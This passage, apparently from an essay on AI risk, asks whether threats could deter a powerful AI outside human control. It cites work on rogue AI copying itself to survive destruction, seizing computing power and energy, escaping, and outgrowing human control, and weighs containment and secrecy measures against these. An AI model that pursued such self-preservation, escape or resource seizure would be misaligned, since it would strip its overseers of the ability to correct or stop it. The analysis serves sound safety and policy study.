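All of this assumes that the AI responds to threats. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory argue that deterrence works only on an opponent who notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behavior to avoid punishment, and that a powerful AI outside human control is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, legal penalties and even military force might lose their effect.

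The most persuasive part of this argument is that an AI can copy itself. Suppose humans had a 99% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others. An AI with 500 copies would still have a better than 99% chance that at least one survived, so a threat to destroy it would do little to deter it.

But survival is not the same as keeping 1% of the world's resources. An AI that wants influence needs data centers, power stations and factories, which are large and easy to hit. A single copy hidden on a stolen server has few resources to lose or to compete with. The AI in Christiano's example has a lot to lose, so humans may be able to deter it by threatening its holdings even if they can't threaten its existence. Such threats work less well against an AI that can achieve its goal in one attack, since it would have no further use for its factories.

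Generous and colleagues recommend watching for rogue AI, studying it on computers cut off from any network, and preparing teams to respond if one escapes. They also want more secrecy about how to detect and counter rogue AI, because developers now train AI on public discussions of these methods. They compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. These measures mostly aim to prevent or defeat an attack rather than threaten to punish one, so they don't depend on whether threats would deter the AI.

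Much greater intelligence could make even those measures useless. Goldstein sets this case aside because the bargaining model does not apply to it, just as people do not negotiate with the ants whose hills they step on. Rendall and colleagues compare humans trying to control a determined superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult, and think the only chance to stop it would be before it became superintelligent. They also report a more optimistic argument from Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to attack nuclear deterrents and countermeasures could protect them. If he is right, humans might keep the ability to retaliate against an AI much smarter than they are, but they would still need some way to keep up with its growth.
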